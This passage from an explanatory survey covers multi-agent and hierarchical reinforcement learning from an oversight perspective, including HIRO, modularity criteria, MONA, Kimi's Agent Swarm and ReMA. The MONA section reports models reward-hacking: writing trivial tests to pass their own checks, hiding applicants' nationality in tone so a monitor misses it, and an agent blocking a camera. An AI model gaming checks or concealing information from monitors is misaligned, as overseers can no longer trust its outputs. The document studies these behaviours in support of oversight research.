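2. The method subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with 0. Only A and A still has a positive value, 8 − 5 = 3, so the agents choose it.
3. Another round brings no improvement, so the agents play A and A.

In a hunting game with eight predators, all the methods did well when there was no penalty for attacking alone. As the penalty rose to 5, the older methods tended to stop attacking, while the multi-round method still did well. But it needs more computation, which grows with K(N + 1) for K rounds and N agents, compared with N for QMIX. With eight agents and three rounds, that is 27 compared with 8. The agents also have to know one another's provisional choices before they act, so they no longer decide separately, and an overseer has another interface to check.

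### When the simple division is good enough

Many tasks don't need these repairs. One is a common benchmark that uses battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with one agent per unit. Tao and colleagues explain that QMIX suits this benchmark because a single agent's choice at a single moment has little effect on the total score. In one scenario, for example, 750 of the 1,000 available points come from damage to the enemy.

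They also give an example where two agents do best by attacking the same enemy, so the right target depends on the partner. One enemy is weaker and gives a small bonus. Against a partner that chooses at random, attacking the weak enemy is worth 0.875 on average, and attacking either of the others is worth 0.775. Both agents therefore pick the weak one, which is the best joint choice, so the decomposition gives the right answer even though QMIX's assumption is false here.

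On the actual benchmark, the multi-round method was among the best in six scenarios, QMIX was among the best in three, and QTRAN was among the worst in five. Hu and colleagues report larger gains over QMIX on some hard StarCraft maps and on simulated football. But their agents also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so removing the restriction may not account for all the improvement.

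Access to the whole team during training can also help without splitting the team's value among the agents. In MAPPO, a popular method that does this, each agent learns its own policy, but a central *critic* estimates how well the team is doing. IPPO is the same method without the central critic. *TABX* (2026) reports that both did well in most of its simulated battles, but that IPPO beat MAPPO in three scenarios, possibly because a central critic can generalise poorly or give misleading estimates. QMIX beat independent learners in several scenarios. None of these methods has clearly replaced the others, and *Coordination Matters* (2026) still includes VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAPPO and IPPO among its standard comparisons.

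### A manager whose worker improves

The agents so far have been equals, but in *hierarchical reinforcement learning* one agent instructs another, much as a language-model orchestrator does. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) used a method called HIRO to train a manager and a worker to control a simulated four-legged robot. Every few steps, the manager asks for a change in the position of the robot's body and limbs, and the worker moves the joints to try to achieve it.

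The manager's reward comes from the task, such as reaching the end of a maze. The worker is rewarded only for getting close to what the manager asked for:

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

where s is the robot's position, g is the requested change and s′ is the position after the worker's next action.

The manager and the worker both learn from stored experience, which requires much less new practice than learning only from the latest attempts. But the manager's old records become misleading as the worker improves. Suppose that early in training the manager asks for five metres forward and the worker stumbles forward one metre. The manager then stores a record of five metres requested and one metre moved. Once the worker learns to cover the full distance, that record is no longer accurate, but the manager still learns from it.

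HIRO corrects for this by changing the instruction in the record:

1. It takes a stored instruction along with the worker's actions and their result.
2. It considers ten possible instructions: the original, the change that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change.
3. For each one, it calculates how closely the current worker's actions would match the recorded ones.
4. It replaces the original instruction with the best match and leaves the rest of the record alone.

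If aₜ is a recorded action and μ(sₜ, gₜ) is what the current worker would do, the best match is the instruction with the smallest

Σₜ ‖aₜ − μ(sₜ, gₜ)‖²

In the example, "five metres" would probably become something close to "one metre", which is roughly the instruction today's worker would need to move as the old worker did.

With the correction, the best policies reached the goal in 99% of attempts in a maze, 92% when the robot had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a gap and walk across it. Without the correction, training still went quite well on the easier tasks but was clearly worse on the two tasks with blocks, though Nachum and colleagues show this only as learning curves, without final scores. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) also found that relabelling made learning faster in a U-shaped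 maze.

Nachum and colleagues also tried training the worker on random instructions first, then freezing its weights while the manager learned, so that the old records stayed accurate. This worked better than HIRO on a simple task of collecting apples and avoiding bombs, which suggests that HIRO's correction is imperfect. But it did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed to learn different movements for different stages. Freezing a part makes it easier to predict but prevents it from learning skills that its earlier training didn't cover.

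Another limitation of the correction is that once "five metres" has become "one metre", the record doesn't show what would happen now if the manager asked for five. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) makes this objection, since a manager needs to evaluate both the instructions it gave and others it might give. An alternative called HAC replaces the instruction with the place the worker reached. That can also mislead, because two workers may reach the same place but collect rewards of 1 and 10 on the way.

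Relabelling the manager's records also doesn't help the worker, which has to learn while its instructions keep changing. *S3* (2026) argues that methods like these treat only the symptoms, and instead trains the manager to choose goals whose results it can predict with confidence. HIRO's correction is still in use, for example in *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025). The most direct remedy, as *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) notes in its overview of the field, is to train the manager and worker separately. Researchers often train the worker first, while the manager picks among its skills roughly at random.

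## Which learning rules keep the parts of a system separate

Training the parts of a system at different times stops them from interfering with one another, but sometimes they have to learn together. It then helps to know that a correction meant for one part won't change the others. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik et al., 2021) shows which reinforcement learning algorithms can keep corrections separate in this way.

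Their example is a restaurant where Colette heats the tortillas, Remy adds the meat and Alfredo wraps the burritos. Customers fall sick from bad meat and leave angry reviews. Remy should replace the meat with tofu or something else, but Colette and Alfredo should carry on as before, because their work was fine and the restaurant also relies on it for quesadillas. If the reviews lead all three to change what they do, Colette and Alfredo will have to relearn skills they already had.

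### Static and dynamic modularity

To define "separate", Chang and colleagues measure how much information two parts share. One can write out any part of a learning system, such as a neural network, as a string of symbols. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The information that two strings share is the length saved by describing them together:

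I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

If two networks consist of separately drawn random numbers, knowing one doesn't help to describe the other, so I is zero. If one network is a copy of the other, describing both takes hardly more than describing one, so I is about K(x). These values hold only up to a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the strings.

A system has *static modularity* if no two of its parts share information:

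I(fᵏ : fʲ) = 0 for all k ≠ j

This describes a system at one moment. *Dynamic modularity* is the same condition after an update, given the state of the system before it:

I(fᵏ_new : fʲ_new | x, f_old) = 0 for all k ≠ j

Here f_old stands for all the parts before the update, and x is the record of what happened when they last ran. Because x is given, two parts can still count as separate even if they worked on the same task.

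The main theorem is that updates preserve dynamic modularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The parts shared no information at the start.
- The training signals they receive share no information, given x and f_old.

Giving subagents separate starting points is therefore not enough to keep them separate, because they will still change in related ways if they all receive the same feedback.

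No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Chang and colleagues replace the second condition with a test on a diagram, which they call the *modularity criterion*. The diagram shows every quantity the learning algorithm calculates, with arrows to each quantity from those it depends on. The algorithm passes if, once x and f_old are known, no path of influence links one training signal to another. In practice, this means looking for an intermediate quantity that feeds into several signals. Anyone with the source code can apply the test before training starts.

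The step from the definition to the diagram assumes faithfulness, which means that signals share no information only if the diagram shows no link between them. This assumption is doubtful for ordinary code, because a short program can recalculate every signal from x and f_old. Given x and f_old, then, no signal adds information about another, and almost any algorithm would satisfy the definition. It seems safer to treat the criterion as a check on whether an algorithm uses one calculated quantity to correct several parts, which is still useful to know.

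### Which algorithms pass

Chang and colleagues treat each action an agent could take as a separate part. Each action has a function that calculates a bid in the current situation, and a fixed rule chooses among the bids.

In *policy-gradient methods*, the bids determine the probability of each action, and training raises or lowers these probabilities according to how well things went. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a typical algorithm divides by a total over all the actions:

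p(k) = exp(bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ)

Every signal depends on that total. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent tries the first and gets a reward of −1. The update lowers the first bid in proportion to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and raises the other two in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2, although the agent tried neither. All policy-gradient methods fail the criterion for this reason, including PPO (proximal policy optimisation), one of the most widely used.

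*Temporal-difference methods* instead learn to predict the total reward that will follow each action, and train on the prediction error. Suppose the restaurant predicts a score of 1 after each of the three cooks' actions, but the review gives 0. A multi-step method can compare every prediction with the final result, so all three cooks get an error of 0 − 1 = −1. Multi-step methods therefore also fail to keep the cooks separate, because the same sum of rewards enters each cook's training signal.

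A single-step method compares each prediction with the immediate reward plus the best prediction at the next step:

δₜ = rₜ + maxⱼ bⱼ(sₜ₊₁) − bₖ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the situation at step t, rₜ is the reward and k is the chosen action. The errors are now

- heating: 0 + 1 − 1 = 0
- adding meat: 0 + 1 − 1 = 0
- wrapping: 0 − 1 = −1

No calculated quantity enters two of these signals unless the sequence contains a loop, in which two different steps lead to the same situation. Single-step methods therefore pass when there are no loops.

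Independent signals can still be unfair. Alfredo gets the blame for the first bad burrito because he acted last. If each update corrects the whole error, the prediction for wrapping a meat burrito is now 0, so Remy gets an error of −1 on the second burrito. If tofu has a predicted score of 0.9, Colette's error on the third is only 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. After a few rounds, the right person gets the blame, as long as Alfredo's network can tell meat burritos from tofu ones.

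A method that passes the criterion must still meet the theorem's first condition, that the parts start out separate. DQN, a well-known single-step method, fails this condition because it calculates all its predictions with one network, so its parts share weights from the beginning. Methods that store each prediction in a table, such as basic Q-learning, satisfy both conditions. Among methods that use neural networks, the only one Chang and colleagues knew of that satisfies both was their own *cloned Vickrey society* (CVS), though they note that giving each action its own network would fix the others. In CVS, the actions bid in an auction for the right to go next. The winner pays the second-highest bid and receives any reward plus the top bid at the next step. This gives each action an incentive to bid what it is worth.

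### Does separation help a system adapt?

Chang and colleagues compared CVS with PPO and with a version of PPO that gives each action its own network (PPOF). PPOF's parts start separate, but its training signals don't stay independent. The test problems resemble a series of rooms, each containing a key, where the agent has to choose the door the key fits. After training on one problem, the agent moved to another with a single decision changed, such as A → B → D instead of A → B → C.

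CVS and PPO learned the original problems at similar speeds, but over ten random seeds, CVS adapted fastest in all nine transfer problems. The gap was widest when the last of three decisions changed. There, PPO needed 13.9 times as much experience as CVS, and PPOF needed 6.1 times as much. PPOF seemed to unlearn the first two decisions, which were still correct, and then learn them again. CVS took six hours to process ten million samples and PPO took three, so in computing time the largest advantage over PPO falls from 13.9 times to about 7.

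Another experiment tested forgetting. The agents learned the sequence A → C, then B → D in a different context, then returned to the first task. CVS recovered more than ten times faster than PPO, but so did PPOF. Separate networks alone seem to have been enough to prevent forgetting here, although PPOF had been as slow as PPO to learn the second task. Chang and colleagues say theory doesn't yet explain when independent signals matter more than separate networks. CVS also differs from PPOF in using an auction and learning values, so the experiments can't show that independence made CVS faster.

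The theory is also asymptotic. It describes what happens as strings grow without bound, so it makes no exact prediction about a particular network on a particular computer. The criterion gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish a slight dependence from a strong one.

The most important limit for oversight is that the guarantee covers only one update at a time. Over many updates, each part learns from situations that the others helped to create, so the parts become less independent. Chang and colleagues expect this and think the parts of a learner *should* come to work together. A modular learning rule therefore prevents a correction to one part from immediately changing the others, but it doesn't keep their behaviour independent over a whole training run.

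### Applying the theory to separate language models

The theorem covers decisions within one policy, so extending it to a team of language models takes some guesswork. Policy gradients fail the criterion because competing actions are normalized by the same total. Two language models with separate weights each have their own total, so they aren't linked in this way. Policy gradients may even be fine inside a part, since the version of CVS in these experiments also used PPO updates.

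But a shared reward would link the models. If the hospital's searcher, analyst and writer all train on the doctors' rating of the finished report, that rating enters all three training signals, as the review did in the multi-step method. Value decomposition also links the agents, because it trains every agent on the error in a single team total. The signals would be separate if each model trained on a rating of its own part and the algorithm didn't compare these ratings with an average for the whole team.

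The condition on the starting point is harder to meet. Two language models fine-tuned from the same base model share most of their information before the hospital does anything, and two copies of one model share nearly all of it. If they also continue to share weights, as in iterated amplification, updating one also updates the other.

The original result still applies inside each model. Using policy gradients to correct one of the analyst's habits may change its other habits, even if the searcher and the writer never change.

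### Agents respond to changes in one another

Separate training signals can't prevent a part from adapting to the others, because adapting to circumstances is much of what makes something an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The chance of getting it is

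- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%

If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse will start going left. It would also go left if the cheese stayed where it was but the ice sent the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time. A rock of exactly the right size may block a pipe as well as if someone had chosen it, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe got wider.

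Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. If a heater starts cooling the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently had they known what the heater would do. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is generally not an agent once its weights stop changing, but the training process that produced it is.

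Many methods for learning about causes assume *independent causal mechanisms*, meaning that changing one mechanism does not change the others. This is similar to behavioural independence. For instance, altitude affects temperature in the same way in every country, however mountainous the country is. Kenton and colleagues show that this assumption fails for an agent's decision rule, which depends on any other rule that can change which action is best for the agent. In the hospital, the searcher's ranking of studies affects which ones the analyst should read carefully, so an analyst that keeps training will probably change its reading habits when the searcher changes its ranking.

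An overseer therefore has to arrange behavioural independence between parts that learn. One way is to freeze the other parts while one learns. Another is to choose tasks and rewards for which a part's best action is the same whatever the others do.

The definition also suggests how to test whether the analyst's habits depend on the searcher. The hospital has to swap the searcher, let the analyst train until its method settles, and compare that method with the old one. Swapping the searcher without retraining the analyst only shows how the analyst's present habits handle new input. Even an analyst with fixed weights can adapt in context, so it needs time to work with the new searcher before anyone concludes that it hasn't responded.

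Testing one part while holding all the others fixed can miss indirect effects. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose what to do. Suppose the actions start to have different effects on the world. If the critic can't change, the actor will keep following the old predictions, so its behaviour won't respond to the new effects. Normally, though, the critic would learn new predictions and the actor would follow them, so the pair together does respond. Modelling only the critic as an agent would wrongly suggest that the system has no incentive to influence the world.

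When a person and a robot pursue exactly the same goal, Kenton and colleagues' procedure for identifying agents wrongly attributes the decisions of both to a single agent. The researchers hope to correct this, but the error suggests that experiments of this kind may not distinguish a team trained on one reward from a single agent with several outputs.

These results assume that agents always find their best response and learn about every change the experimenter makes. Real models don't always do either, so an analyst may respond to the searcher less, or more slowly, than the theory implies.

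### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

Dependence between parts is most worrying when an early step learns to make a later one look good. Passing the modularity criterion doesn't prevent this. In a single-step method, each step's training target includes the prediction for the next step, so over many updates a later reward still affects the first decision.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that blocks this route. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action on all the rewards that follow it, while MONA trains it only on the immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Leaving out any discount for delay, step i trains on

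- ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T
- MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. It must not depend on what happens after the action. An agent can therefore still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps whose purpose the overseer can see.

MONA is designed to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward for an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps combined. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, the reward for an action gives the agent no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to win approval for the present action, perhaps by misleading the overseer, so MONA does not prevent single-step hacks.

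The MONA paper tests its method in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but useless. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. When trained with MONA, it wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA models received less reward in training but did better on hidden tests of the real problem.

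In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept the loan. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

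MONA came close to that limit, and ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it. Both models' summaries were readable, and a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in them. But the ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through tone, which gave the reader information it was not supposed to get. It described the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, that model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly moved.

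In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and it still learned to hide the information in the tone. They suspect it already tended to avoid the subject before their training began.

Farquhar and colleagues also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, the copy's decisions earned nearly as much reward as the trained model's, so the tone of the summaries seems to have swayed any reader. Later the trained model did much better than the copy, which they interpret as the model learning to coordinate the two steps. But the gap was about as large under MONA, where the summaries were neutral and the model had only become better at judging them.

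The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box and one point. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to do this, while MONA agents did not. In a version using PPO, an agent that blocked the camera every time at the start of training stopped doing so when trained with MONA. This shows that MONA changes which behaviour training favours, and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the trick.

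### What counts as approval

The protection depends on how the overseer forms its judgement. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the resulting reward as approval, and the hacking came back. The summariser could no longer coordinate with a later version of itself, but it learned a tone that swayed the frozen model.

Asking a better forecaster can cause the same problem. If traders in a prediction market notice that a summary hints at nationality, they may correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer will then approve the summary without knowing why. The safest rule is for overseers to judge an action by whether it would help them finish the task themselves, but this is also the most restrictive. A less restrictive rule is to judge whether the action looks useful if the agent continues the task, without seeing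 what the agent does next.

MONA limits performance because agents can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have trained the program not to play it. But MONA can do better than imitating the overseer. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the trained agent will do at least as well as that expert, assuming perfect optimisation.

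Developers can also compromise by letting a reward reinforce actions taken up to a few steps earlier, a limit called the horizon. In Camera Dropbox, agents with poor approval needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but this also made them more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, a longer horizon remained safe. In real tasks, nobody knows in advance how many steps a hack will take. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, for which they thought better monitoring would usually be enough.

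### Later tests, and separate agents

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the data released with the original PPO experiment. By the end of training, the ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. But the approval given to the MONA agent came from a perfect calculation of how useful each action was, which real overseers won't have.

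Heath therefore replaced the calculation with two small models trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. It is still unknown whether learned approval is safe after full training.

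There is also little evidence about MONA in systems with separate agents. In the language-model experiments, one model performed both steps, so MONA separated the rewards but not the weights. Training on the second step could therefore still change how the model did the first.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested two agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion, with the agents taking turns to win at very low prices, and MONA to prevent it. The agents experimented with signals, such as using the size of an opening bid to reveal how much they could afford, but under both methods they eventually bid honestly up to their limits. Since lasting collusion didn't develop even under ordinary reinforcement learning, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it. The researchers suspect the training setup was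 at fault.

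## Language-model managers and workers trained by reinforcement learning

Language models now manage other language models in commercial products. Developers of an orchestrator and its subagents have to decide which models to train and what to reward each one for. Both choices affect whether an overseer can still check the parts separately.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 84 sources up to 4 May 2026, half of them reinforcement learning methods. An *orchestration trace* is the record of a whole run, including each decision to start a subagent, each message and tool call, and each step that combines results.

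### What earns a reward, and who gets the credit

The simplest scheme rewards the team for a correct final answer. Developers can also reward one agent's result, a role such as critic, a single reasoning step, a tool call, a message, or how the work is managed, such as how much of it runs in parallel. Most of the larger systems in Zhang's survey combine several of these rewards, with weights that their developers set by hand.

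A reward for the whole team has to be converted into a training signal for particular models and decisions. Of the 84 sources, 23 assign a signal to individual agents, 10 to roles, 8 to the orchestrator's decisions, 5 to turns in a conversation and 2 to messages. The other 36 include many benchmarks and older works of theory. Only one of the 84 estimates what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message, and none trains the orchestrator to decide when to stop.

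Long runs make credit hard to assign. A commercial swarm may take 1,500 steps, and a single score at the end gives little information about any one of them. Academic experiments mostly use runs of 10 to 100 steps, so Zhang warns that a credit rule may work less well in a commercial system than in these experiments.

Another difficulty is that nobody sees what would have happened if the orchestrator had chosen differently. Suppose it starts a helper only for hard questions and gets 60% of those right, compared with 80% of the questions it handles alone. The helpers may still be useful, because without them it might have got only 40% of the hard questions right. Finding out requires running the same hard questions without helpers.

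Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has disclosed the most about its training. It has published its reward and its reasons for the design, but too little about its data and experiments for others to repeat the training. It has not disclosed how it trained the next version, K2.6, which can run up to 300 subagents instead of 100. OpenAI describes its Codex app as a way to manage several coding agents at once, and Anthropic documents how a lead agent in Claude Code hands work to subagents. In the public material that Zhang reviewed, neither company says whether it uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to coordinate. Laboratories may have disclosed more since May.

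### Training the orchestrator while its subagents stay frozen

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model has a mode called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator manages subagents. According to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the orchestrator decides during the task how many subagents to create, what each one specialises in and when it starts. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through its training. The orchestrator treats their answers as outside information, like search results.

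Moonshot's first reason is credit assignment. A drug report may be right even though one searcher was careless, or wrong even though four of the five searchers were careful. A shared reward would reinforce the careless searcher in the first case and discourage the four careful ones in the second.

The second reason is that training everything together can be unstable. Zhang cites some evidence from teams trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular method that has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above their average. Training became unstable when developers applied GRPO to a team without changes, and comparing each agent's rewards with that agent's own average helped.

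These are sensible reasons, but Moonshot reports no comparison with a swarm whose subagents also learn. In the experiments with HIRO, the manager-and-worker robot, freezing helped on a simple task but hurt on harder ones.

Moonshot replaced the frozen subagents once during training. It started with small ones to save computation and later switched to larger ones, so the orchestrator had to adapt to the new subagents. Zhang calls the frozen phase a first stage, but Moonshot's report describes no later stage in which the subagents learn.

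### Keeping the orchestrator from working alone

The orchestrator's reward in *Kimi K2.5* has three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of subtasks the subagents complete.

The last term alone might not be enough. Suppose that early in training, the orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time when it works alone and 30% of the time when it delegates, although with practice delegation would reach 70%. If only success is rewarded, the orchestrator learns to stop delegating and never gets that practice. Moonshot calls this *serial collapse*. A bonus of 0.3 for creating subagents raises the average reward for delegating from 0.3 to 0.6, above the 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps delegating.

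But the orchestrator could then create idle subagents, do the work alone and earn 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Moonshot calls this *spurious parallelism* and uses r_finish to prevent it. If r_finish is worth up to 0.3 and the subagents complete 90% of their subtasks, the orchestrator earns 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.27 = 0.87 by delegating, but still 0.8 by creating idle subagents.

Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the result is rewarded. Under Moonshot's definition, the orchestrator earns r_parallel by creating subagents, whether or not they save time, although Zhang describes it as a reward for real gains in speed. A completed subtask also isn't necessarily correct. While λ₂ is above zero, an orchestrator could raise its reward by handing out trivial subtasks.

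Moonshot also limits how long a run may take, counted in *critical steps*. When several subagents work at the same time, only the slowest counts:

critical steps = Σₜ ( orchestrator's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest subagent in stage t )

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start four subagents. If each subagent takes 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 critical steps. If one takes 65 and the others take 5 each, the total work is the same but the stage counts as 66, so a limit on critical steps encourages the orchestrator to divide the work evenly. The limit does little to discourage useless extra subagents, as long as they finish within 20 steps. A person who wants to read everything the four subagents did has to read 80 steps in either case, so a division that runs quickly can still be slow to check.

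The training tasks also favoured delegation, because a single agent would struggle to finish them within its limits. They included searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. The orchestrator's prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel.

None of these rewards or limits depends on whether a person can check the parts. The orchestrator learns to divide tasks in ways that are fast and give good results, which may or may not suit an overseer.

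### How well the swarm works

*Kimi K2.5* compares the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three tests. BrowseComp involves finding facts that are hard to locate on the web, WideSearch involves collecting large sets of facts, and Moonshot's own test covers searching, downloading, reading and long-form writing.

| | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
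| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Much of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp may come from giving each subagent a fresh context rather than from teamwork. A single K2.5 agent that could discard its history whenever its context became too long scored 74.9, which recovers 14.3 of those points. The remaining 3.5-point difference was measured in a single run of the test.

The time savings are more impressive. The swarm reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, with the largest savings at the highest scores. In the Kimi launch post, Moonshot reports that running times fell by 80% in its internal tests.

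Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, so serial collapse doesn't seem to have happened. But Moonshot reports no results for an untrained orchestrator or for training without the two bonuses, which makes it hard to tell how much each part of the method contributed.

### What freezing protects

Freezing the subagents' weights mainly protects behavioural independence, and only in one direction. The subagents can't adjust to the orchestrator, so an overseer who has tested how a subagent reads a clinical trial doesn't need to repeat the whole test each time the orchestrator learns something. The orchestrator, however, learns whatever works with these particular subagents. If they tend to stop after five search results, it may learn to assign every search twice. That habit wastes effort if someone later installs more thorough subagents, and a habit of trusting the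 subagents' answers could do real damage if the replacements are less reliable.

The subagents' inputs also change. As the orchestrator learns, it may write instructions unlike those the overseer tested, much as the upper levels of the book summariser received summaries unlike those they had trained on. Subagents with frozen weights can still adapt within their context during a long subtask.

Information independence comes more from how Moonshot built the swarm than from freezing the subagents. Each subagent works in its own context and returns only the relevant output, which leaves few ways for subagents to affect one another outside the interface. Freezing probably helps keep the messages readable, because the subagents can't learn a private code with the orchestrator the way the translation models did in the experiments on language drift. But an orchestrator can still discover wordings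 that affect frozen subagents in ways a person wouldn't expect. When Farquhar and colleagues rewarded a summariser based on a frozen model's decisions, the summariser learned a tone that swayed the model.

Training subagents for a frozen main model carries a similar risk. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) reviews many such systems, in which subagents learn to search, build a memory or plan for the main model. In one, QAgent, a search subagent earns a reward if the frozen model answers correctly after reading the documents the subagent found. This ties the search to a useful result, but the documents that lead one model to the right answer aren't necessarily the ones a person would consider the best evidence.

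Freezing the subagents does not make their errors independent. The subagents in Moonshot's tests all ran on K2.5, so if one misreads a certain kind of table, the others probably will too. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes swarms whose orchestrator can choose a different underlying model for each subagent, which might help, although the errors of different models also overlap. The orchestrator can also spread its own mistakes. If it wrongly tells ten subagents that a drug left the market in 2015, all ten may ignore later studies, and their agreement will then be very weak evidence that they are right.

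### Training a planner and a reasoner together

Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReMA*, trained both sides of a team. A planning agent reads a mathematics problem x and writes a plan m. A reasoning agent then reads the problem and the plan and writes the solution y:

P(m, y | x) = π_plan(m | x) × π_reason(y | x, m)

The two agents start as copies of the same model. One learns while the other stays frozen, then they swap. The reward for both depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct, with additional terms for things such as format. Each agent therefore learns with a fixed partner during its own turn, but over many turns the two still adapt to each other.

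The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven mathematics tests. Two of the comparison methods train a single model, either to solve problems directly or to write a plan before the solution.

| | Untrained | One model, trained | One model, trained to plan first | Planner and reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.1 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
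| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 |

The pair came first with all three models, but not by much. Qwen's gain over the untrained model comes almost entirely from two small tests, where the pair solved 6 problems out of 30 instead of 2, and 23 out of 40 instead of 19. On four of the other five tests, the pair did slightly worse than the untrained model. Wan and colleagues also trained models to judge which of two answers is better. The pair was again best with Llama 3.1, but with Qwen it did worse than both kinds of single trained model (70.2%, compared with 71.2% and 72.4%).

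The agents did not always keep their assigned roles during training. In one experiment, the planner could break the problem into parts, rewrite it more simply or give no plan. A pair of models with only 1 billion parameters quickly settled on giving no plan, which avoided the penalties for badly formatted ones. With 8 billion parameters, the planner learned to adjust its approach to the difficulty of the problem. Wan and colleagues also mention that agents reversed roles under some reward settings. An overseer with separate checks for plans and solutions would have no plan to check when the planner gave none, and might apply each check to the wrong kind of work when the agents reversed roles.

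In a longer version, the agents each take several turns and share one set of weights, with different instructions for each role. Accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and the average gain on the seven tests was about 5%. In a small trial with 133 problems, sharing weights made learning noticeably faster than using separate ones. But certain limits on the length and number of turns led the model to repeat itself at great length or give empty responses after a few turns. Sharing weights also means that a correction to the planner can change the reasoner, regardless of what the modularity criterion shows about their training signals.

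### When one agent stops contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines what each agent contributes after ReMA training. The method is to block the model's attention to one step of the conversation, so that this step can't influence what follows, and see how much the model's predictions change:

influence of step t = D( predictions with step t, predictions without step t )

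where D measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. If the difference is small, the step hardly mattered, however long or sensible it looked. The measure resembles the test for positive listening, in which one changes a message to see whether the receiver reacts.

In the ReMA-trained pair, the reasoning agent had substantially less influence than the planning agent, unlike in the untrained pair. The researchers call such an agent a *lazy agent*. Since they compared the same two roles with and without training, training seems to have caused the difference. The reasoning agent was supposed to carry out the work, but after training the planning agent's messages affected the result more.

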